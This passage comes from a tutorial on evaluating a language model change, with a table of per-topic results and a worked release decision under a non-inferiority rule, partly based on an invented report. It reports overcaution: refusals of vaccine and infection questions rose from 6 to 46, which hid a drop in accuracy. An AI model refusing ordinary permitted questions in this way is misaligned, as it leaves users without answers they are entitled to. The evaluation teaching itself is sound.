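| Other medicine and biology | 60, 54 | 46, 44 | −0.5 (−2.0 to +1.0) | 3 | Pass |
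| Everything else | 70, 82 | 59, 58 | +0.8 (−0.5 to +2.0) | none | – |
| Pooled by use | – | – | +0.1 (−0.9 to +1.1) | 2 | Pass |

Software can do most of these calculations. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs a paired significance test and computes an interval for the difference in one step.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) provides a real example of a control run, since it repeated part of its test on the same models. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18. In the invented report, the unaltered model lost 15 correct answers about vaccines and infection and gained 16, so random variation could explain many of the 42 losses but not the net loss of 24.

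Under the rule, the developer can't release this version. The true fall on vaccines and infection might be less than 5 points, since the interval starts at 2.9, but the developer had to rule out a fall of more than 5 points and did not. The pooled result doesn't show the problem, and neither does accuracy on answered questions, which rose from 76.5% to 78.9% in the stratum that failed.

The developer can also use the first table to help decide what to fix. Refusals about vaccines and infection rose from 6 to 46, so the developer should read those 46 questions, narrow the intervention and test the new version on questions that were not used to adjust it.
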